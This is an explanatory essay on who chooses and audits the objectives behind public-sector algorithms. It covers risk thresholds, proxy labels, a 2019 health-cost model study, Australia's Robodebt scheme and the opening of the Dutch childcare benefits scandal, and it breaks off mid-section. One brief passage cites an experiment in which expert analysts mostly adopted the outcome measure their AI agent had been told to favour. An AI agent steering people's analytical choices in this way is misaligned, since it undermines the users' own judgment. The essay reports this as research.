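# Who audits the objectives public agencies give their algorithms

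## How an agency's goal becomes a rule or a score

Public agencies use software to decide which benefit claims to check, which payments to hold back, which debts to raise and how much care a person receives. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom have all run such systems. Each system has an objective, meaning what its designers built it to achieve. Ministers may state a goal in a speech or a budget paper, but the objective applied to claimants depends on the system's rules, the outcome it predicts, the score at which staff act, and the figures the agency uses to judge the results.

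Much of the public argument about these systems concerns mistakes, such as wrong data, faulty calculations or higher error rates for one group than another. But a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still serve a goal the agency should not have, or only part of the goal it should have. It is often unclear who can question the choice of goal.

### Fixed rules and trained models

A fixed-rule system applies a rule that people wrote beforehand, such as "if the tax record shows more income than the claimant declared, raise a debt". Australia's Robodebt scheme used such a rule, based on income averaging, which divides income for a longer period equally over its fortnights, whatever the person earned in each. For a trained model, developers supply records of past cases with their outcomes, and a statistical procedure finds which combinations of characteristics went together with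 the outcome. The model then gives each new case a risk score, a number used to rank people or claims by the predicted chance of that outcome.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain why it matters whether software applies a fixed rule or uses a trained model. Software that applies a fixed rule replaces an official who would have applied the same policy. A trained model also develops the policy, because whatever best predicts the chosen outcome becomes the rule. This can seem to take politics out of the decision, although people still had to choose the outcome. Wang and colleagues also criticize how officials write rules by hand. Officials start from a vague sense of who deserves help, pick attributes that seem relevant, and rarely test whether the resulting policy meets its goal. A fixed rule is easier to read than a model, but that doesn't mean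 anyone has examined its purpose.

### From a promise to a set of past cases

An agency makes five choices in getting from a minister's promise to a letter to a claimant. It decides how to name the problem, what rule to write or outcome to predict, which past cases to learn from, where to put the cutoff, and what to count as success. This section illustrates these choices with a hypothetical agency that pays a housing benefit to 10,000 households and whose minister has promised parliament that everyone will receive the correct amount.

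That promise covers people who receive too little as well as people who receive too much. But the finance ministry has already written savings into the budget, and savings come only from the second group, so officials call the problem "overpayments". Underpaid households can drop out of the goal at this point without anyone arguing against helping them.

Governments often leave a policy's aim unstated, according to Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, and while officials can work with a vague aim, a model needs a measurable one. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, suggest that having to write the objective down may usefully expose hidden trade-offs. Whether it does depends on who writes the objective. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork with a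 corporate data science team and found that the team's definition of the problem was always open to negotiation, and that explicit ethical considerations rarely shaped it. This finding applies to public agencies only by inference. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who may receive support. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem.

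After naming the problem, the agency must write a rule or, for a trained model, pick a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The invented agency picks "overpayment found". This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the agency cares about, which here is whether households receive the correct amount. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people and predicts the probability of a missed payment. Wang and colleagues argue that the proxy will nearly always differ somewhat from the real aim, because developers can seldom observe that aim directly. The aim may also have more parts than one variable can capture, or the institution's aim may differ from society's. Their example is a police force that wants to maximise speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads.

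The model then needs labels. A label is the value of the target variable recorded for one past case. Suppose the agency has files on 4,000 earlier checks. Each file gets a 1 if the investigator recorded an overpayment and a 0 if not. Households that nobody checked have no label, so the model learns only from the kinds of household that investigators chose to check. If an investigator recorded an overpayment by mistake, the file still gets a 1. Testing may not reveal such errors. Passi and Barocas point out that developers usually test a model on cases labelled through the same process as the training cases, and when both sets contain the same mistakes, developers cannot tell when the model is wrong.

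Adding data to a model can worsen its predictions of the true outcome when the label differs systematically from that outcome, a problem Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) call label bias in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. This assumes that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. A model that includes the neighbourhood will still give that person a higher score, which accurately reflects their higher chance of arrest because the neighbourhood is still heavily policed. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of arrest but worsens the prediction of crime. An agency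 that has always inspected some districts more than others should expect the same problem if its label is "overpayment found", even though its accuracy figures would go up.

An agency's past interventions can also distort labels. If the agency once sent reminder letters to households with irregular earnings, many of them will have corrected their declarations, and their files will show no overpayment. A model trained on those files treats irregular earnings as safe, which is true only while the agency keeps sending the letters. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models, which now write much analytical code, allow for this kind of effect. In one setting, a child-welfare hotline, families whose cases staff opened for investigation also received services that made a second report less likely. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the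 six models they tested in August 2026 produced code that dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or health care settings. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99–100%.

So whoever writes the instructions still chooses the target, and if they leave it out, the software chooses one. Analysts may not notice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was told to favour.

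### Where to put the threshold

To act on a risk score, an agency must choose a threshold, the score above which it checks, delays or refuses a claim. Any threshold short of certainty produces some false flags, people the system selects who did nothing wrong and owe nothing. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps the model fixed, compares thresholds that express different priorities, and notes that the choice between them is "rarely neutral".

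The invented agency shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a claim contains an overpayment, *R* the sum the agency recovers if it does, *c* the cost of a check and *h* the harm that a check does to a household that owed nothing: the worry, the hours spent finding old payslips, perhaps a late rent payment. A check is worth making when

*p* × *R* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

The left side is the expected recovery, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the expected harm of a false flag. Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*c* + *h*) / (*R* + *h*). With *R* = €1,500, *c* = €150 and *h* = 0, the agency checks every claim with *p* above 0.10. If it counts the harm of a false flag as €500, it checks only claims with *p* above 0.325.

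Suppose, again for illustration, that 600 of the 10,000 households have a *p* of 0.5, 1,400 have a *p* of 0.2 and the remaining 8,000 have a *p* of 0.05, and that these probabilities are accurate.

| Invented agency | Harm counted as €0 | Harm counted as €500 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 600 |
| Overpayments found | 580 | 300 |
| False flags | 1,420 | 300 |
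| Sum recovered | €870,000 | €450,000 |
| Sum recovered less cost of checks | €570,000 | €360,000 |
| The same, less €500 per false flag | −€140,000 | €210,000 |

Both columns use the same model and data, with the same accuracy. Changing only the objective changes the outcome for 1,400 households. The agency could not have determined from the data whether *h* should be €0 or €500. Wang and colleagues observe that for most applications there is no agreement on how to weigh wrongly selecting someone against wrongly passing someone over. An agency that never discusses this still implicitly sets a value for *h*, usually zero.

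Other fields set such cutoffs more openly. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats action above a predicted probability as a question of welfare and lists fraud detection among the applications. It gives the example of American guidelines that recommended aggressive preventive treatment for breast cancer once a patient's predicted risk passed a specified level. Because the guidelines state that level, a doctor can look it up and dispute it.

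Sometimes the budget sets the threshold. If the invented agency has staff for only 600 checks and starts with the highest scores, it will check the same 600 households whether it counts the harm of a false flag as €0 or €500. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse the equivalent problem for agencies that hand out help. In their model, the agency ranks categories of people and serves them in order until the money runs out, so everyone ranked below the cutoff category has no chance of getting help. They prove that the relative gap between groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as resources shrink, even when the agency treats everyone within a category alike. A finance ministry can therefore change who gets help by changing the agency's budget, even if the algorithm stays the same.

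The choice of threshold also depends on how the agency measures success. If the agency reports the sum recovered, the minister sees €870,000 at the lower threshold and €450,000 at the higher one, and will reasonably prefer the lower. That figure leaves out the 1,420 false flags. A team whose performance target is money recovered also has little reason to raise the threshold later.

Underpaid households are missing from every line of the table. A household that should have received €1,500 more has the label 0, exactly like a household that received the right amount, because the target variable counts only overpayments. The model therefore has no way to rank it higher, and the shortfall will come to light only if a check made for some other reason happens to reveal it. The agency would count even that check as a false flag in its statistics. Better predictions would not help, because the minister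 promised to pay everyone correctly and officials left out underpayments when they defined the problem.

### Errors and wrong objectives

One way to tell whether a complaint is about the objective or about an error in pursuing it is to ask whether more accurate data and a more accurate model would settle it. They would if a clerk typed a salary with an extra digit and the software, which was looking for overpayments, mistook a correct payment for one and raised a debt. They would not settle the complaint of the underpaid household, or of somebody who thinks one false flag in every two checks is too many, because both object to the objective itself.

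Passi and Barocas discuss a clearer case from American universities, "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. It may then split a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition at some institutions, into four smaller awards for wealthier students who will pay the rest themselves. The predictions can be excellent, but one commentator they cite concluded that the process was ethically flawed from the beginning. Passi and Barocas argue that blaming a bad initial question overlooks the practical work of deciding what "student quality" means and how to weigh it against revenue. If they are right, questioning only the minister about the objective will often miss the people who decided it in practice, some of whom may not have realised they were deciding it.

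A poor proxy falls between the two kinds of complaint. The agency's stated purpose may be unobjectionable while the target variable measures something else. An objective is what the system actually pursues, so a poor proxy makes the objective wrong even when the agency's intentions are good.

### The 2019 health care study

The best-known early demonstration of this involved a commercial tool in the United States, though public bodies used similar ones. Health systems bought the tool to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The tool did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical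 costs in the following year.

As a prediction of cost, the score was fair by a common standard, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. About $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The score therefore understated their need even though it predicted their cost accurately.

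Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. In a simulation, they swapped healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different labels, and the change was smaller, though still large. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. People often quote the simulation's figures as the result of replacing cost with a better proxy. All the trained models predicted reasonably well, so a buyer comparing accuracy figures would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label mattered so much.

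The tool fell short of its stated goal of identifying health needs, although Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to predict cost reasonable, since one purpose of the programme was to save money and cost was the industry's usual measure. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected only a small part of the disparity. The manufacturer confirmed the results on its own national data, and a trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the measured bias by 84%. Independent researchers were able to begin this work, in which patients had no part, because they had obtained the tool's inputs, its outputs and the exact quantity it predicted, which outsiders seldom get.

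### Audit, disclosure and appeal

Audits and impact assessments are two of the main ways people outside an agency can challenge what its systems do. An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm or a supreme audit institution, the state's independent auditor of public spending, such as the UK's National Audit Office. What an audit can find depends on its criteria. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses a risk score that American courts use when deciding whom to hold before trial. Journalists had shown that it produced more false positives for Black defendants. Narayanan asks whether, if they had found no disparity, it would be just to jail people for crimes they might commit. An audit for bias does not answer that question, which is one reason Ragnedda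 and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to establish who chose the objective. An impact assessment is a written review of a system's purpose and likely effects. It normally comes before the system goes into use, when the objective is still easy to change, but the agency often writes it.

Disclosure means that an agency publishes information about a system or hands it over on request. The agency may describe the system in an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems agencies use, or release documents and code under freedom of information law. Disclosure does not change a system by itself, but it gives journalists, researchers and claimants information they can use, and more detail makes it more useful. A register entry for the invented agency might read "helps staff select claims for review", which would be true of both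 columns in the table. To identify the objective, a reader would need the target variable, the source of the labels, the threshold and the reasons for it.

An appeal asks an official, a tribunal or a court to change a decision about one person. A lawsuit can also challenge the rule behind the decision. Ombudsmen, independent officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, can examine a pattern of cases but usually can only make recommendations. Appeals come after the harm and require a decision to challenge. A household that is checked and owes nothing may never receive a decision, and an underpaid household that nobody checked won't receive one either. A claimant who wins gets the debt cancelled, but the threshold that led to the check stays the same.

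An objective is contestable if someone with the standing and the information to challenge it can change the outcome. For any system, we therefore need to know who can question the objective, when, with what information, and with what power to change it. In the invented agency, the analyst who set *h* to zero knew about the choice from the start but had no authority over the policy, while the minister who had that authority saw only the sum recovered.

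## Robodebt and the savings that depended on averaged income

The invented agency turned a promise to pay everyone correctly into a search for overpayments. Australian officials made a similar choice in 2014 and 2015, when they designed the scheme later called Robodebt. It compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and it raised debts against people who did not explain the difference. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and closed in June 2020, after a Federal Court case established that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

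Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt: the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of policy and social security law. The fullest account of their dealings comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

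### The savings target

The idea came from Human Services' compliance staff, who were under pressure in 2014 to do more checks. According to a summary of the inquiry's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom of information law, officials generally saw social security as a good place to find savings. The Coalition government elected in 2013 had made budget control one of its main priorities. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

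The next month Human Services sent Morrison an Executive Minute, a briefing used to get a minister's decision. It included a proposal to review 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, which officials estimated would save about A$1.2 billion. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March covered the same number of reviews, with estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion. In May the government announced a wider package, Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from the income reviews, though the package also brought in federal police to work on welfare fraud.

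Human Services had been matching its records with the tax office's for years. Each year, compliance officers reviewed by hand the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. At that pace, 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 years. The savings in the Cabinet proposal work out at about A$1,270 per review, including reviews that would find nothing. In the Royal Commission's view, the thinking behind the plan ignored that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

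### Why the savings needed averaging

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer and the period it covered, which the employer could give as the whole financial year. To work out fortnightly earnings from that total, a compliance officer had to read the file, ask the recipient and, if that failed, require the employer to supply more detail. Human Services could hardly have done this 866,857 times and still saved A$1.1 billion.

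Income averaging removed the work, because a computer could divide the total by the number of fortnights. The Royal Commission connected averaging to the savings in a chapter sealed until 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records the inquiry's finding that the Executive Minute linked averaging to an online process, and that this process allowed for so many reviews and such large savings.

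Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Averaging would not have produced the savings if officials had continued to use it that way. Under Robodebt, the system averaged a person's income automatically if they did not reply, if they gave an explanation that the department did not accept, or if they agreed with the tax office's total. The burden of proof moved from the department to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

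Human Services also had to keep recipients away from its staff, because staff time cost money. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website. The Royal Commission called this "vital to the anticipated savings".

As a result, people could be given a debt because they had not replied. In pilots in mid-2015, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond, a far higher share than the costing had assumed. Many of the people the scheme wrote to had left the benefit system years before, and some had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. When someone did not reply, the department averaged their income, so a person whose letter went to an old address could be given a larger debt than someone who received the letter and had payslips. By 27 January 2017 the department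 had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The invented agency's threshold formula helps explain why the scheme grew so large. If officials expect a computer to make each check for almost nothing, and leave out the harm to people who owe nothing, the threshold is close to zero and almost every discrepancy looks worth pursuing. Human Services consulted no outside group about how the scheme might affect recipients. It also underestimated the cost of a check. The online system failed so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

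### A debt for someone who owed nothing

An invented worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The worker declares everything correctly and receives A$6,500 in benefit over the year. The employer reports the A$26,000 as earned over the whole financial year.

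| Invented worker | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Averaging moves half of the worker's wages into the months without work. The worker therefore receives a demand to repay nearly all the benefit, though the true debt is zero. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no overpayment.

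Someone else might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, received benefits for half of those fortnights and concealed the income. That person would owe exactly A$5,850. Both people have the same annual total, so the rule calculates the same debt for both. Averaging gives the right answer if income is steady, so officials could reasonably use it when a recipient confirmed that it was.

Logging on to the website did not necessarily help. The system asked recipients to confirm the employer's name, the total and the period. The worker in the example could truthfully confirm that A$26,000 was the year's income, and the system would then use that answer to calculate the debt. The Royal Commission found that recipients were not warned of this. It also found no sign that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the 10% penalty, which depended on the person having failed to report a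 change in income.

Most recipients' incomes fluctuated. The Conversation reported that more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had variations of over A$200. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, the main unemployment payment, at the start of 2015–16, and some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left during the year.

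Human Services had evidence of the problem before Cabinet considered the plan. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed. An agency trying to recover the correct amount should have dropped the proposal after that result. But Human Services had a savings target, and any debt that somebody paid counted equally towards it, whether true or false.

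### The 2014 legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

Social Services' lawyers identified the legal problem at the start, advising in late 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income and that a debt calculated by averaging might not comply. The department's policy staff agreed, and in January 2015 one of them strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the proposal. The Executive Minute to Morrison therefore included Social Services' view that the plan would need a change in the law.

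Such a change would have meant asking parliament to alter the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition. It would also have forced the government to publicly defend recovering money this way. Officials avoided this by changing how they described the plan. They removed the references to averaging, wrote that no legislation was necessary, and told Cabinet that the measure would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments.

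The lawyers had no power to stop another department's proposal, but Wilson was senior enough to pursue the matter. The Royal Commission accepted that she did not know Human Services would go ahead with averaging. However, it concluded that she had refrained from enquiring too closely because Human Services resisted the advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

Cabinet's budget process should have tested both the legal position and the savings. The Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that examines budget proposals, approved the package on 25 March 2015, only 33 days after Morrison's signature. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the package was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio in that budget. A checklist included a question on whether legislation was required, and ministers took the answer "no" to mean that someone had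 obtained legal advice to that effect. Ministers who had not worked on the plan saw nothing that would have led them to ask about averaging.

The Department of Finance has to agree to the costing of measures like Robodebt. Robodebt's costing depended on how many people would reply, how many discrepancies would turn out to be debts, and how large the debts would be. The pilots showed that the assumption about replies was badly wrong, and the department later had to accept that it had overestimated the other two. But the pilots took place after Cabinet had approved the measure and the savings were in the budget. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of Human Services but did not send it. The Royal Commission concluded that the focus on delivering the promised savings meant stopping "was never an option".

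### The Ombudsman's investigation

Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 and went from contacting about 1,000 recipients in the last stage of the trial to sending 20,000 letters a week. Within months, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of wrong debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had warned her managers earlier that year that the process could not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, about the errors caused by averaging income.

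Tudge could have taken these complaints to his senior colleagues. Instead he made the system easier to use and added a manual step before averaging, but kept both averaging and the reversed burden of proof. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision bound him, though it thought he could still have investigated and raised the problems. Ministers had approved the plan without a proper account of it, and their approval then became a reason not to re-examine it.

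The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative in January 2017 and intended to cover the scheme's legality. Three Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained a second opinion from a lawyer who had worked on the first. She now advised that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. Social Services sent the Ombudsman only this new advice.

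Human Services had meanwhile given the Ombudsman the Executive Minute, which referred to a change in the law. When his office asked about this, Social Services handed over the 2014 advice as well. Its officials said that Human Services had since adjusted the plan by giving recipients a chance to correct the tax data, so the earlier concerns no longer applied. This was false, because the plan had included that chance from the beginning.

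The Ombudsman therefore had both pieces of advice before he published his report in April 2017. The Royal Commission criticised his office for not getting its own legal advice and for being reluctant to use its powers to compel answers. Human Services staff treated the report's wording as negotiable, and nobody from the Ombudsman's office told them otherwise. The published report described many technical faults but did not question whether the law allowed averaging. In it, the Ombudsman said he was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

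That finding is close to circular. If the available information is an annual total and the rule divides it evenly, a debt is accurate whenever the computer divides correctly, so the A$5,850 debt in the example would count as accurate. The Ombudsman tested whether the software followed its business rules and accepted the departments' assurance that those rules followed the law.

Ministers and officials later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, including to rebut a Senate committee that had criticised it. In 2019 the Ombudsman's office drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report. Renée Leon, by then head of Human Services, objected and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain", a statement the Royal Commission found misleading. The Ombudsman removed the section.

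Parliament has since required public servants and agency heads by law to help the Ombudsman (The New Daily, 2025). This should make it harder to withhold documents, but it would not have made the Ombudsman publish his doubts in 2017, when he already had the advice that raised them.

### Tribunal decisions that nobody published

Recipients could also take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set it aside. Several members did so because averaging, by itself, was not evidence of what a person had earned. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, the tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged tax data could not legally establish a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

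Human Services complied with the tribunal's decisions in individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal Carney's ruling. In a 2018 case, Social Services discontinued an appeal after a government lawyer noted that it would make the question of illegality public. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so recipients with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning that someone else had won. Even the Ombudsman seems not to have known about these decisions.

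Carney published his criticisms in an article in April 2018. The article and another tribunal decision led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the department could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging income that employers had reported to the tax office. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had acted on the advice.

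### Amato and the class actions

In February 2019 a recipient named Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Government lawyers advised the following month that averaging could not establish a debt in her case, because her income had varied. Human Services then used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without having to defend averaging before the judge or concede the point. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling.

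The cases did lead the government to ask the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser in court matters, about the scheme as a whole. In an opinion delivered on 24 September 2019, he advised that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, did not receive the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The government then settled with Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

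The legal reasoning in Amato's case differed little from what Social Services' lawyers had written in 2014 and Carney had decided in 2017. Officials had been able to leave the legal advice in draft and confine tribunal rulings to individual cases, but in the Federal Court they had to answer Amato's claim or concede it. The court's declaration was public and applied to the method itself.

Amato was also helped by the law's clear aim. The Royal Commission explained that the fortnightly test reflected the purpose of benefits, which was to support people when they earned little or nothing. By challenging averaging, Amato was therefore also challenging an objective that conflicted with the one parliament had set. If parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, she would probably have lost, however unfair her debt. The case did not end the pursuit of savings. Leon recalled Robert saying that the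 government would "double down", which the Royal Commission took to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts.

A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim of unjust enrichment, which alleged that it had kept money it had no right to. The government then promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. These debts totalled about A$1.75 billion, of which about 381,000 people had already paid A$746 million.

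The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement provided a further A$112 million, which the minister for government services, Bill Shorten, described as interest in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients received less than A$300 and one in four received less than A$50. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a renewed claim based on evidence that emerged at the Royal Commission.

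### What the scheme saved and cost

Budgets for 2014–15 to 2021–22 included A$4.772 billion in expected savings from Robodebt. This is much more than the original A$1.7 billion because it covers a longer period and later extensions of the reviews, which eventually reached the 2017–18 financial year. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme actually saved A$406 million, about 8.5% of the budgeted amount. Setting it up, running it and winding it back cost A$971 million, which left the government A$565 million worse off. That estimate dates from 2023, before the second settlement.

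The estimate leaves out most of the harm to recipients. The Royal Commission did not try to estimate the wider costs to society. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme, and it knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. Many people who proved that they owed nothing still spent weeks looking for old payslips or dealing with debt collectors.

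The financial loss made the scheme easy to condemn, but it does not show whether the objective was wrong. If the law had permitted averaging and most people had paid, Robodebt might have met its target, and the invented worker would have contributed A$6,435 to the savings.

### The corruption findings and the budget rules

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption body's independent inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025, and the six and 33 other witnesses gave evidence to it in private.

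In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its former chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official.

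The Royal Commission had been harsher on some of them. It found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why a plan that had needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the anti-corruption investigators attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because they did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

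These findings concern dishonesty, which was only part of what went wrong. If officials had described averaging accurately and ministers had still approved it for the savings, there might have been no corruption to find. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and cooperation with the Ombudsman. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* records that the government agreed, at least in principle, to all 56 recommendations, which also included public access to the rules behind automated decisions and a body to audit them.

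Four of the Royal Commission's budget recommendations deal with legality. They would require officials to state whether a measure needs a change in the law, and to attach any legal advice on that point when they circulate the measure to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. In 2015 this would have given the Expenditure Review Committee the lawyers' advice.

Recommendations 15.5 and 15.6 deal with the savings figures. Under 15.5, Social Services and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, must document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind any budget measure on compliance, including the data sources. Under 15.6, they must give Finance that documentation when they ask it to agree to the costing, so that Finance can test the assumptions. For Robodebt, Finance could have asked why officials expected so many people to reply, or why they expected large debts from files that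 compliance officers had passed over. It could also have asked how the department would work out fortnightly income without contacting employers, and an honest answer would have revealed the averaging.

Finance examines a costing to check whether the savings will materialise. Officials could accurately document how many people would fail to reply and how much the government would collect from them, and the costing would be sound even if many of those people owed nothing. Recommendation 12.3 comes closer to addressing the choice of objective, because it calls on the government to consult the main welfare organisations about changes to the social security system before implementing a project. But by the time they are consulted, Cabinet may already have counted the savings in the budget.

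## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a trained model, a list of suspects and a harsh repayment rule, whereas Robodebt rested on one fixed rule. People often treat the three as a single story about a discriminatory algorithm. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used all three. It paid childcare benefit to parents who worked or studied and used registered childcare. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, between 2004 and 2019 parents had to repay everything they had received, sometimes for the smallest mistakes, and the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

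The risk classification model scored applications for childcare and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The suspects list named people whom the office suspected of fraud, and staff checked every application or change that these people submitted. If a check found a small error, the all-or-nothing rule let the office reclaim a whole year's benefit, even from a family that the model had never selected and that was not on the suspects list.

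The fullest account is *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income families, and parents pay the rest. The office pays in advance and settles the final amount later. In December 2012 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that parents who had not paid their full share to a childminding agency had no right to any benefit. The tax authority decided to reclaim the full amount in such cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that a missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

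Suppose two invented families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year, and each leaves €100 of its own share unpaid.

| Invented families | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs covered | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit for the year | €14,400 | €4,995 |
| Debt if benefit follows the costs actually paid | €96 | €33 |
| Debt under the all-or-nothing rule | €14,400 | €4,995 |

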